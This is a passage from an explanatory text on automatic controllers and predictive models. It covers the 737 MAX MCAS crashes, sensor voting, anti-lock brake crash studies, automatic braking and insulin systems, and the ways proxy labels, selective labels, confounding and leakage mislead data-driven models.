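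Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with the same sensor feeding MCAS. At one point early in the flight, the left sensor showed an angle of attack of 18° and the right one −3°. The pilots could stop a nose-down command with a trim switch on the control column, but MCAS gave another if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switch. This makes sense with a working sensor, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack and so the reading. On flight 610, the reading stayed too high no matter how far the nose came down.

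The captain countered about 20 activations in a little over five minutes, trimming the nose back up each time, and kept control of the aircraft. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for and read a checklist for unreliable airspeed, because the bad sensor had also corrupted the captain's speed and altitude displays. The captain then handed over control without describing how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too briefly after each activation, so the stabilizer moved further nose-down every time. Within about a minute, the pull on the column exceeded 100 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

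Pulling back on the column normally interrupted a nose-down command to the stabilizer. Boeing disabled this interruption while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to act when a pilot was pulling the nose up too far. That was reasonable for a real stall, but it meant that pilots could not use this natural defence when MCAS responded to a false indication of a stall.

Boeing's safety analysis treated a single sensor as sufficient because it classified an unintended MCAS command in normal flight as "major", a category that did not require a second sensor. The more severe "hazardous" category would have required a chance of sensor failure below one in 10 million, which generally means using two sensors. KNKT estimated the actual failure rate on the 737 MAX at about one in a million flight hours. The "major" classification relied on pilots to recognize the problem and correct it promptly,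 but the probability calculations did not include human error.

That assumption became harder to defend as the design changed. Boeing first limited MCAS to moving the stabilizer by 0.6° at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests. The stabilizer could move at most 4.2° nose-down, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move it all the way. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An alert meant to appear when the two sensors disagreed did not work because Boeing had not enabled it correctly.

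### The second crash and the dispute about the crew

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that 157 people died and that the captain had 8,122 flying hours. This time the sensor had broken in flight. The official Ethiopian account, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), attributes the crash to MCAS repeatedly commanding the nose down in response to the false angle-of-attack reading.

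The FAA and Boeing had already given pilots instructions for the fault after the first crash. According to the investigators' preliminary report of April 2019, the crew switched off the stabilizer's motor as instructed but could not move the stabilizer by hand. They apparently switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The investigating bodies disagreed about the crew's role. AIN (2022), an aviation news service, reported that the US National Transportation Safety Board wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their management of thrust. The pilots had left the engines under automatic control despite an excessive-speed warning, and high speed makes the stabilizer harder to move by hand. The board also criticized the airline for not preparing its pilots for the fault. The French accident bureau, BEA (2023), accepted the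 Ethiopian findings about MCAS but objected to the analysis of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS first activated.

These objections fairly describe what pilots could have done, but they do little to defend the original design, which needed an ordinary crew to diagnose the fault while alarms sounded and the aircraft kept pushing its nose down. One of the three crews on these flights managed this in time, with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit.

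### Comparing and voting

The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. The planned changes listed by KNKT include limiting MCAS to one command for each episode of high angle of attack, and capping the size of that command so that pilots keep enough control using the column alone. The message warning that the sensors disagree would also work. The revised software reads both angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time.

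When two sensors disagree, for example reading 2° and 23°, the comparison shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. The new MCAS can switch itself off in this case because the crew can fly without it. A function that has to keep working needs at least three sensors.

With three, the simplest method is to use the median, the middle reading. Suppose two sound sensors give 2.1° and 2.4° and a faulty one gives 23.2°. The average is 9.2°, a figure that none of the three supports. The median is 2.4°. However far off the faulty reading is, the median always falls within the range of the two sound ones:

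- If the faulty reading is above both, the median is the higher sound reading.
- If it is below both, the median is the lower sound reading.
- If it falls between them, it may be the median itself, but then its error is small enough not to matter much.

The median also protects the loop starting with the first bad reading. A comparison needs a threshold and a short wait, because working sensors differ slightly and the system would otherwise keep rejecting good ones. Designers often combine the two methods by having the controller use the median while a monitor excludes any sensor that stays far from the others for too long. Only two sensors then remain, and if they disagree, there is no majority to show which one is wrong.

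All of this relies on the sensors failing independently. If each fails once in a million hours and the failures are unrelated, the chance that two particular sensors both fail in a given hour is one in a trillion. But sensors of the same type, in the same weather, can share a cause of failure. If two of them go wrong in the same way, the median follows the faulty pair and the vote excludes the correct one.

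### Air France flight 447

The same weather disabled all the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. The A330's computers work out airspeed from three pitot probes, which are tubes that face the oncoming air. French investigators concluded that ice crystals had blocked the probes at 35,000 feet, causing the speed readings to drop and disagree.

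Unlike MCAS, the automation detected that its data were bad. It disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust and switched to a control mode without the usual protection against a stall. The pilots had to fly an otherwise sound aircraft by hand, at night, with unreliable airspeed readings. Keeping the nose and the thrust roughly where they had been would probably have been enough, since valid readings returned within about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ocean a little over four minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

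The investigators noted in their 2012 final report that the pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The automation had correctly stopped acting on false data, but that protects an aircraft only if the crew or simple backup controller that takes over can immediately control it without those data.

The pilots were now closing the feedback loop themselves, and the stall warning misled them. The system treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

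## Automatic controllers compared with human operators

With reliable sensors, a feedback controller can outperform a skilled person at the task it was built for. This may not prevent accidents, because a person usually still chooses the speed, the route and when to act. Researchers have studied both task performance and accident prevention at length for anti-lock brakes, and have reached different conclusions about the two.

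### Nine vehicles and one expert driver

In *A Comprehensive Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Test Track Performance Evaluation*, Forkenbrock, Flick and Garrott (1999) looked for conditions in which a vehicle stops worse with anti-lock brakes than without them. They tested nine passenger vehicles, from compact cars to sport utility vehicles, both lightly laden and at their maximum weight. One professional driver with 17 years' experience made every stop.

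With the system on, the driver stamped on the brake pedal three times in each test. With it off, the driver usually had six attempts at the shortest possible stop under control, easing the pedal as needed and letting no more than one wheel per axle lock. Only the shortest stop of each kind counted. These rules favoured the driver, who had twice as many attempts and knew what surface was coming. Drivers made no controlled stops on grass and gravel, so the comparison there is with a stop on locked wheels. The table gives the average change in stopping distance with the system on. The wet sealant is a coal-tar coating that simulates a badly worn wet road.

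| Surface | Lightly laden | Fully laden | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete | 9.8% shorter | 12.7% shorter | driver's best effort |
| Wet asphalt | 11.4% shorter | 17.2% shorter | driver's best effort |
| Wet polished concrete | 16.7% shorter | 23.1% shorter | driver's best effort |
| Dry asphalt, in a curve | 11.9% shorter | 19.5% shorter | driver's best effort |
| Wet sealant, in a curve | 18.9% shorter | 32.4% shorter | driver's best effort |
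| Grass | 7.1% longer | 6.9% shorter | locked wheels |
| Loose gravel | 30.0% longer | 24.6% longer | locked wheels |

With each vehicle at each load counted separately, these five paved tests and a straight stop on the wet sealant give 106 comparisons, and the driver stopped in a shorter distance in five. Three of those five were in lightly laden vehicles, by margins of 3.7% to 9.2%. The other two came from a single vehicle on the dry curve, where its system needed 22.5% more distance than the driver when lightly laden and 11.4% more when full. In hard cornering, that system released the brake pressure at every wheel and kept it very low for the first few seconds. It was also the only one of the nine systems that measured sideways acceleration, though Forkenbrock and colleagues did not establish whether that was the cause.

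Stopping distance alone can be misleading. In one test, the road was wet asphalt under one side of the vehicle and slippery epoxy under the other. With the system off and the brake pedal pressed hard, every vehicle spun out of its lane. Two of them stopped in a shorter distance than with the system on, but they ended up nearly 3 m outside the 3.7 m wide lane.

The driver also needed time to learn the epoxy surface, whereas the controller had to find the grip afresh in every stop. After workers resurfaced the epoxy, the driver's best stops without the system in the next vehicle were far longer than the stops with it on. The gap narrowed with the following vehicle, once the driver had got used to the new surface.

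### Why gravel reverses the result

On pavement, an anti-lock brake keeps each tyre near its friction peak, at a small slip. On loose gravel, a locked wheel digs in and pushes a growing heap of stones ahead of it, and the force needed to push the heap slows the vehicle. A rolling wheel climbs over the stones and builds up a much smaller heap. Braking force on gravel is therefore greatest at or near full lock, which the controller is designed to prevent. All nine vehicles stopped sooner on gravel with locked wheels, whatever their load.

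The controller is working as designed here. Forkenbrock and colleagues call the result a design compromise, since a locked wheel cannot steer. Designers could let the wheels slip more before the system intervenes, which would shorten stops on gravel and soft snow, but drivers would then lose some steering on every other road. Feedback doesn't help when the best braking requires more wheel slip than the designer allowed.

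### The crash record

Results like these led brake experts to expect a clear fall in crashes. Kahane, an analyst at the regulator NHTSA, made an early check using fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993. Nobody knew how far each car had travelled, so the analysis compared crashes that the brakes might affect with control crashes that they should barely affect:

$$\text{change} = \frac{A_1/C_1}{A_0/C_0} - 1$$

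$A$ is the number of crashes of interest, $C$ is the number of control crashes, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without anti-lock brakes. In the last two model years before each model got the system, there were 431 fatal run-off-road crashes and 1,021 control crashes, a ratio of 0.422. In the first two model years with it, there were 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.540. Fatal run-off-road crashes therefore rose by 28% relative to control crashes, which roughly cancelled the reductions in other kinds of fatal crash.

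Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, repeated the analysis with data from 1995 to 2007. They also corrected for air bags, which many models had gained at about the same time. Their main results for passenger cars were:

| Type of crash | Change with anti-lock brakes | 90% confidence bounds |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −6% | −8% to −4% |
| At-fault collisions with other vehicles on wet, snowy or icy roads | −37% | −45% to −29% |
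| All fatal crashes | −1% | −4% to +2% |
| Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −13% | −20% to −5% |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes | +9% | +3% to +15% |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes on wet, snowy or icy roads | +34% | +20% to +50% |

With the brakes, at-fault collisions on slippery roads fell by 37%, as expected from the track tests. By an informal estimate in the same study, the damage and minor injuries avoided were worth about as much as the equipment cost. But the brakes saved hardly any lives on balance, because more people died in crashes where the vehicle left the road. That increase was largest on slippery roads, where the system is most likely to act and had done very well on the track.

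One weakness of the method is that a model may have gained a stronger engine or a sportier image in the same year as anti-lock brakes, and so attracted different drivers. That could explain an increase in one group of models. It is less likely to explain the slippery-road increase, which Kahane and Dang found separately in four groups of cars, including models that had dropped anti-lock brakes as standard equipment.

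### Do drivers misuse the brakes?

When anti-lock brakes activate, the pedal may vibrate and the system may make a noise. A startled driver might release the pedal, or pump it as people once learned to do on ice. In a national telephone survey by NHTSA, many drivers did not know what anti-lock brakes did, and 18% did not know whether their car had them.

From 1995 the regulator, carmakers and insurers ran campaigns telling drivers to keep their foot down on the brake. The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes fell from 28% in the early data to 9% over the following years, so misuse may well explain part of the early figure. According to Kahane and Dang's summary, Harless and Hoffer (2002) found the 1993 to 1995 increase almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking, and found no increase in their data for 1996 to 1998.

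Misuse is a less convincing explanation for what remained. Kahane and Dang suggest that some drivers may still not know how to use the system, but they have no direct evidence of this, and a staged emergency gave the idea little support.

Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (1999), in *Driver Crash Avoidance Behavior with ABS in an Intersection Incursion Scenario*, told volunteers that the study was about ordinary driving. On the fourth lap of a test track, when the volunteer was 2.5 or 3 seconds from a crossroads, a cable pulled a foam replica of a car 6 feet into the lane. The researchers reviewed the videos and found no driver who lifted a foot because the pedal surprised them or who pumped anti-lock brakes.

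### Do drivers steer off the road?

A car with locked front wheels slides straight on however far the driver turns the steering wheel. With anti-lock brakes the car still steers, so a panicked swerve that would have had no effect with locked wheels might take it off the road. The foam car was mainly a test of this idea.

The results supported the first half of the explanation. On dry pavement, 94% of the 192 drivers both braked and steered, as did 98% of the 53 drivers on wet pavement, and some steered violently. Only two drivers left the road completely, both on dry pavement and both with anti-lock brakes. Two-thirds of the drivers on dry pavement had anti-lock brakes, so both cases would fall in that group about 44% of the time by chance alone.

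On wet pavement, all 17 drivers with conventional brakes hit the foam car, compared with 58% of the 36 drivers with anti-lock brakes. On dry pavement, 45% of drivers with conventional brakes and 38% of those with anti-lock brakes hit it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the drivers on dry pavement, 69% never pressed the pedal hard enough to lock a wheel or set off the anti-lock system, so the two kinds of brake were in effect the same for them. An anti-lock controller only moderates the braking the driver applies, so it cannot help a driver who brakes too lightly.

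The experiment cannot rule out the steering explanation, though, because it used a flat track at 35 to 45 mph, while many real run-off-road crashes happen on bends or involve drivers who are drunk or half asleep. A few hundred volunteers are also far too few to detect a 9% rise in something as rare as a fatal crash.

### Do drivers take more risks?

There is some evidence that drivers who feel safer may drive faster or pay less attention, an effect researchers call behavioural adaptation. In a Canadian study by Smiley and Rochford (1991), people who had heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practised hard stops with them drove faster on a closed course. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without the brakes. It reports six ways drivers offset the benefit, including inattention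 that came from feeling safer.

*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) tested whether people drive faster in vehicles with anti-lock brakes. The researchers measured the speeds of 7,464 vehicles from bridges over four Ohio highways and used number plates to identify those with anti-lock brakes. These vehicles were going 0.4 mph faster on average, but after adjustment for site, weather and vehicle age, the brakes made no detectable difference to speed. However, too much trust in the brakes may affect how people drive on a wet bend at night rather than on a divided highway in daylight.

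A later experiment was a better test because it compared drivers with themselves. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent people cars fitted with recording equipment for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without. The brakes had no significant effect on speed, acceleration, steering, following distance or lane changes. The same measurements showed the expected differences between older and younger drivers, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences in driving.

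This is fairly strong evidence that average American drivers did not change how they drove. It is weaker evidence about the minority who take the most risks. The Munich result could still be right, because taxi drivers know their cars well and may have more chance to learn what the brakes can do.

Kahane and Dang found none of the explanations convincing. They do offer one suggestion of their own, which needs neither recklessness nor a wild swerve. A tyre has a limited amount of grip to divide between braking and cornering. As a rough rule,

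$$F_{\text{brake}}^2 + F_{\text{side}}^2 \le (\mu N)^2$$

where $\mu N$ is again the friction coefficient times the load. If braking takes 95% of the available grip, about 31% is left for cornering. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), that is enough for a bend with a radius of about 145 m on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9. With a coefficient of 0.3, the tightest possible bend has a radius of about 440 m. A driver who brakes hard on a slippery road and steers only moderately may therefore start a spin, and an anti-lock brake usually cannot stop a spin that began with the steering. The idea fits the concentration of the increase on slippery roads, and the fact that cars hitting fixed objects sideways accounted for much of it. Nobody has tested it directly.

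### Stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) counteracts a spin. It uses the steering angle and speed to calculate how fast the car should be turning, then compares this with how fast it is actually turning. If the car turns too sharply, ESC brakes an outer wheel, and if the car runs wide, it brakes an inner one. It may also reduce engine power. No driver could match this control, because a car's single brake pedal can't brake each wheel separately.

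Stability control uses the anti-lock system's wheel sensors and valves, but it responds to a loss of control whether or not the driver is braking. The cause may be ice, a swerve or a bend taken too fast. According to a 2007 NHTSA evaluation that Kahane and Dang quote, adding it to vehicles that already had anti-lock brakes cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars and 70% in light trucks and vans, and all fatal crashes by 14% and 28% respectively.

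For cars, the two effects on fatal run-off-road crashes combine as $1.09 \times 0.64 \approx 0.70$, a 30% reduction compared with a car that has neither system. These were early estimates from vehicles on the road by 2004, but the gap between 36% fewer deaths and 9% more is too wide to attribute to early data. The United States has required stability control on all new passenger vehicles since September 2011.

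Anti-lock brakes and stability control differ in their results because stability control deals with more of what goes wrong in an accident. Skill at the task cannot explain the difference, since the two systems share most of their hardware and both outperform any driver. An anti-lock brake corrects one error, a locked wheel, and the driver can still make others. Stability control corrects the skid that comes just before many fatal crashes, including skids that begin with a driver's mistake.

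### Automatic emergency braking

Unlike either of those systems, automatic emergency braking determines when to brake. It uses radar, cameras or both to estimate the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. It usually warns the driver first, and brakes if a collision is close and the driver has not reacted enough.

The main advantage of an automatic controller over a human operator is that it can react faster. In the foam-car test on dry pavement, drivers took about 1.5 seconds to start braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a stationary vehicle appears 30 m ahead. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 14 m to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 22.5 m before braking and hits the vehicle at about 10 m/s. A system that started braking after 0.3 seconds would stop with 11 m to spare. Real systems often wait longer, to give the driver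 a chance to act and to avoid braking unnecessarily.

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, published crash results for automatic emergency braking in January 2025. Vehicles with the system ran into the back of others 46% less often in model years 2015 to 2017, and 52% less often in model years 2021 to 2023. Systems that also detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 9%. The results come from comparing vehicles on the road, not from randomized trials, but the reduction in rear-end crashes is large, and those are the crashes the system is meant to prevent.

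An automatic emergency braking system brakes based on a prediction about what its sensors have detected, so it can brake when the road ahead is clear. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead, some of which mentioned collisions.

Emergencies are rare, which makes false activations hard to avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that a car passes 100,000 signs, bridges and parked vehicles for every real emergency. A system that mistakes one in 10,000 of these for a threat will brake unnecessarily ten times for every real emergency. Designers can require stronger evidence before the car brakes, but then it will brake later, or not at all, in some real emergencies.

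### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to judge many times a day how much to take. Too little insulin leaves their blood glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can make it dangerously low within hours. An automated system reads a glucose sensor under the skin, typically every five minutes, and adjusts an insulin pump.

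This is feedback control with a long delay. The sensor's reading lags behind blood glucose by some minutes, and injected insulin takes an hour or so to reach its full effect. As with the shower in the previous section, a controller that corrected strongly would overshoot, here by pushing glucose too low, and it can't remove insulin already injected. Food raises glucose faster than the loop can safely respond, so users of most systems still enter their meals in advance.

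In a randomized trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brown and colleagues (2019) assigned 168 people either to an automated insulin system or to a glucose sensor and an insulin pump that they managed themselves. Over six months, the automated group's share of time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. In a 12-week randomized trial of another system with 86 people, Tauschmann and colleagues (2018) found that the automated group spent 65% of the time in range, compared with 54% for the control group.

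Both groups in the first trial had glucose sensors, so better information does not explain the gain. The controller more likely helped because it keeps correcting while its user works, eats and sleeps. Time in range is still a proxy for what patients care about most, avoiding blindness, kidney failure and other damage decades later. It is a good proxy because long-term studies have linked lower glucose to fewer complications, but trials of a few months are too short to measure the complications themselves.

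### Ground-collision avoidance

A fighter pilot can black out in a hard turn or lose track of the ground while concentrating on a target. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014, is designed to prevent crashes during such lapses. It repeatedly compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to reach the last point from which it could still recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

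A fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system performs one manoeuvre if the pilot has not done so, and nobody claims that it flies better than the pilot. Its designers put avoiding harm and not getting in the pilot's way ahead of preventing collisions, because a system that pulled up during normal low flying would be dangerous and pilots would switch it off. It therefore waits until almost any conscious pilot would already have acted.

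Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16 and helped to develop the system, credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This count comes from the manufacturer rather than from a controlled comparison, and some of the pilots might have recovered in time without the system. In other cases that seems unlikely. Cockpit footage published in 2016 shows a student who had passed out in a turn. The aircraft dived towards the ground while the instructor shouted over the radio, and then the system pulled it up.

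## How data lead to wrong conclusions

A model built from records does not get the steady corrections that an anti-lock brake gets, so a mistake in building it can affect every decision that follows. Developers can make mistakes when they choose what the model predicts, collect past cases, decide which facts it may use or test the result, and people can make further mistakes when they act on its predictions. The mathematics may still be sound, because developers usually go wrong by misunderstanding what the recorded numbers mean.

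### Spending in place of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product, drawing on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

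No record contains a single number for how ill someone is, so the developers used a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Their software predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input.

The score predicted cost well. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

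The reason is that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get care even with insurance, and that distrust and discrimination may also play a part. The claims data do not distinguish patients who needed care but did not get it from patients who did not need it. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The proportion of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

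Cost was a reasonable choice, since sicker patients cost more on average and the programmes exist partly to save money. Hospitals, public agencies and academics had chosen it too. But a proxy can match the real target well overall and still be badly wrong for one group. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same patients, a model of total cost and a model of active chronic conditions were both reasonably good at finding costly and ill patients. Yet Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the cost model and 26.7% in the chronic-conditions model. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a trial version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced it by 84%.

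These figures describe a product of the 2010s, but *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) finds the same problem in virtually every real use of such models. The paper also shows that when a model is trained to predict a proxy, giving it more facts about each person can make its predictions worse. Its main example is arrest as a proxy for crime.

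Suppose that half of all offences lead to an arrest in a heavily policed district, but only one in ten elsewhere. Suppose also that people who have been in trouble before commit an average of ten offences a year in both places. Two people, one from each district, were arrested twice last year, which suggests about 4 offences in the heavily policed district and 20 in the other. If both then move halfway back to the average, the person in the heavily policed district will commit 7 offences and be arrested 3.5 times, while the other will commit 15 and be arrested 1.5 times.

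A model that includes the district correctly predicts more arrests for the first person than for the second, even though the first commits less than half as many offences. Without the district, it would at least rate the two equally. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out a fact helps in cases like this, where it shifts predictions of the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. Developers usually can't check whether this applies, because they have no record of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate the offences in their study of arrest data.

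### Outcomes that nobody saw

Choosing the right target does not help if the outcome is missing from the records. In a US bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Risk tools predict whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released, but only released defendants can realistically miss court. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determines which ones can be observed.

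$Y = 1$ means that a defendant fails to appear, $X$ is the recorded facts, and $D = 1$ means that a judge releases the defendant. The court wants to know $P(Y = 1 \mid X)$, the chance that someone with these facts would fail to appear. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the observed outcomes instead estimates $P(Y = 1 \mid X, D = 1)$, the chance for someone with these facts whom a judge has chosen to release.

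The share of released defendants who miss court can differ a good deal from the share of all defendants who would miss it if released. Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the records, but the judge can also see whether their families have come to the hearing. Partly on that basis, the judge releases 60 of them, and 6 miss their court date. Of the 40 kept in jail, 16 would have missed theirs if released. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a rate of 10%, but the true rate for the whole group is 22%. If the court relies on the model and releases everyone, 22 people will miss their date instead of the expected 10.

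In reality, nobody knows the figure of 16. It could be anything from 0 to 40, so we can tell from the records only that the true rate is between 6% and 46%. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that detained defendants always appear in court because they have no choice. If the data set counts those appearances as successes, the model will learn a rate of 6%, which is even further from the truth.

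*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a judge may set a bail amount that the defendant then pays or does not pay. Which outcomes are missing from the data may therefore depend on the defendant's wealth as well as on the judge's opinion. Bail can also change the outcome, because a defendant who has paid has a financial reason to come back to court.

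The family in the courtroom is a confounder, something that influences both the decision and the outcome. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) includes an unrecorded confounder when it estimates how many defendants would fail to appear under a new bail policy. Unmeasured confounding is still an open problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) welcomes new statistical methods for it and notes that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is meant to improve.

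*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions when the judge has information that the algorithm lacks. Without further assumptions, the answer is a range, like the 6% to 46% above. To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume that, among defendants with the same recorded facts, the judge's decision to release is unrelated to how they would behave if released. The analyst also has to assume that every type of defendant has some chance of release. The first assumption fails if judges take account of unrecorded information, such as whether the defendant's family is in the courtroom, and it is hard to believe that experienced judges never do.

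Lenders have the same difficulty, since a bank does not find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

### What past treatment leaves in the data

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, and according to one of them, patients with asthma were less likely to die, even though doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia.

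The pattern was real, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that these patients had a lower death rate than average. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors also thought that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner.

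Suppose 8% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, 30% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. The model learns the 8% risk because patients with asthma usually got intensive care, so it gives them a lower risk score than other patients. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know their risk at home, which is 30%. If it sends them home because of their low score, they lose the treatment that made the score low.

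Testing the model on patients it has not seen does not reveal the fault, because those patients received the same treatment. The asthma rule even improves the test score. Caruana and colleagues tried a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, and it found the same pattern. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

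Even a missing entry can reflect a doctor's judgement. Most patients had no recorded result for a blood test called urea nitrogen, and the model predicted lower risk for them, apparently because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. Missing results would no longer help predict risk if the hospital started testing everyone.

The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks. On one data set, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted factors. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but nobody could tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually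 intensive care, for example, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective. A model far more powerful than those networks of thirty years ago would still learn the asthma pattern from the same records, because the pattern really is in them.

### Patterns that expire

A temporary circumstance can mislead a model, as retention contracts did in IBM's model for predicting resignations. Suppose such a contract keeps the staff of a newly acquired company for two years. Hardly any of them resign during that time, so the model associates coming from that company with a low risk of resigning. It still predicts a low risk after the contracts expire, even though the staff no longer have that reason to stay.

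Varshney and Alemzadeh describe another fault in the same data. To train this six-month forecast, the developers labeled everyone still employed as staying, although some were about to leave. If 50 out of 1,000 current employees will resign within six months, 50 labels are wrong, and they belong to the people the company most wants to identify. The developers could correct these labels by waiting six months, but by then the 50 would have left.

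### Test answers in the training data

Developers normally train a model on some cases and test it on others they held back. The test isn't useful if the model gets information about the outcome in a way it couldn't in real use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) calls this problem leakage and defines it as a spurious link between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data.

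Some leaks are obvious once someone points them out. One model for predicting high blood pressure took the use of blood-pressure drugs as an input. In a study of tissue images, the training and test data contained different images from the same patients, although the aim was to make predictions about new patients.

Information from test data can also leak into a model through the choice of measurements, which is easier to miss. Suppose a researcher has ten patients and, for each, 1,024 yes-or-no measurements that predict the outcome no better than coin flips. The chance that a given measurement matches all ten outcomes is 1 in 1,024, so on average one will. The researcher finds it by looking at all ten patients, then trains a model on five and tests it on the other five. The model gets all five test patients right, but it would be right for only about half of new patients. The mistake was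 to select the measurement before setting the test patients aside.

Kapoor and Narayanan sorted leakage errors into eight types and found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The list covers only fields where someone has looked for leakage, so it does not show how common leakage is overall. The true number of affected papers is probably much higher.

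Of 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had published their complete code and data, four claimed that complex models were better than logistic regression, and those four were the only ones with leakage. In one, researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. In another, the inputs included proxies for the outcome. After the leakage was corrected, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three of the papers, and in the fourth it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC. These corrections remove the evidence that the older models had made a breakthrough, though they are little evidence of what newer models could do.

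*Bridging Discovery and Treatment* (2025), a review of cancer biomarkers (biological signs that help doctors detect or treat cancer), warns that leakage still produces accuracy figures that do not hold up in independent groups of patients. It adds that most of the evidence comes from research on methods, not from forward-looking trials of biomarkers.

### What an alarm is worth

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a model that has passed a fair test. Suppose 2% of the people in some group have a disease. A model detects 80% of those who have it, which is its sensitivity, and correctly clears 90% of those who don't, which is its specificity. Out of 1,000 people, 20 have the disease, and the model raises an alarm for 16 of them. It also raises an alarm for 98 of the 980 healthy people. The share of alarms that are right is

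$$\frac{16}{16 + 98} \approx 14\%$$

so about six out of seven alarms are false. As with emergency braking, the harmless cases far outnumber the real ones.

The model classifies 898 of the 1,000 people correctly, or 89.8%. A model that never raised an alarm would classify 98% of them correctly. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan list relying on plain accuracy when one outcome is rare among the problems that make published results look better than they are.

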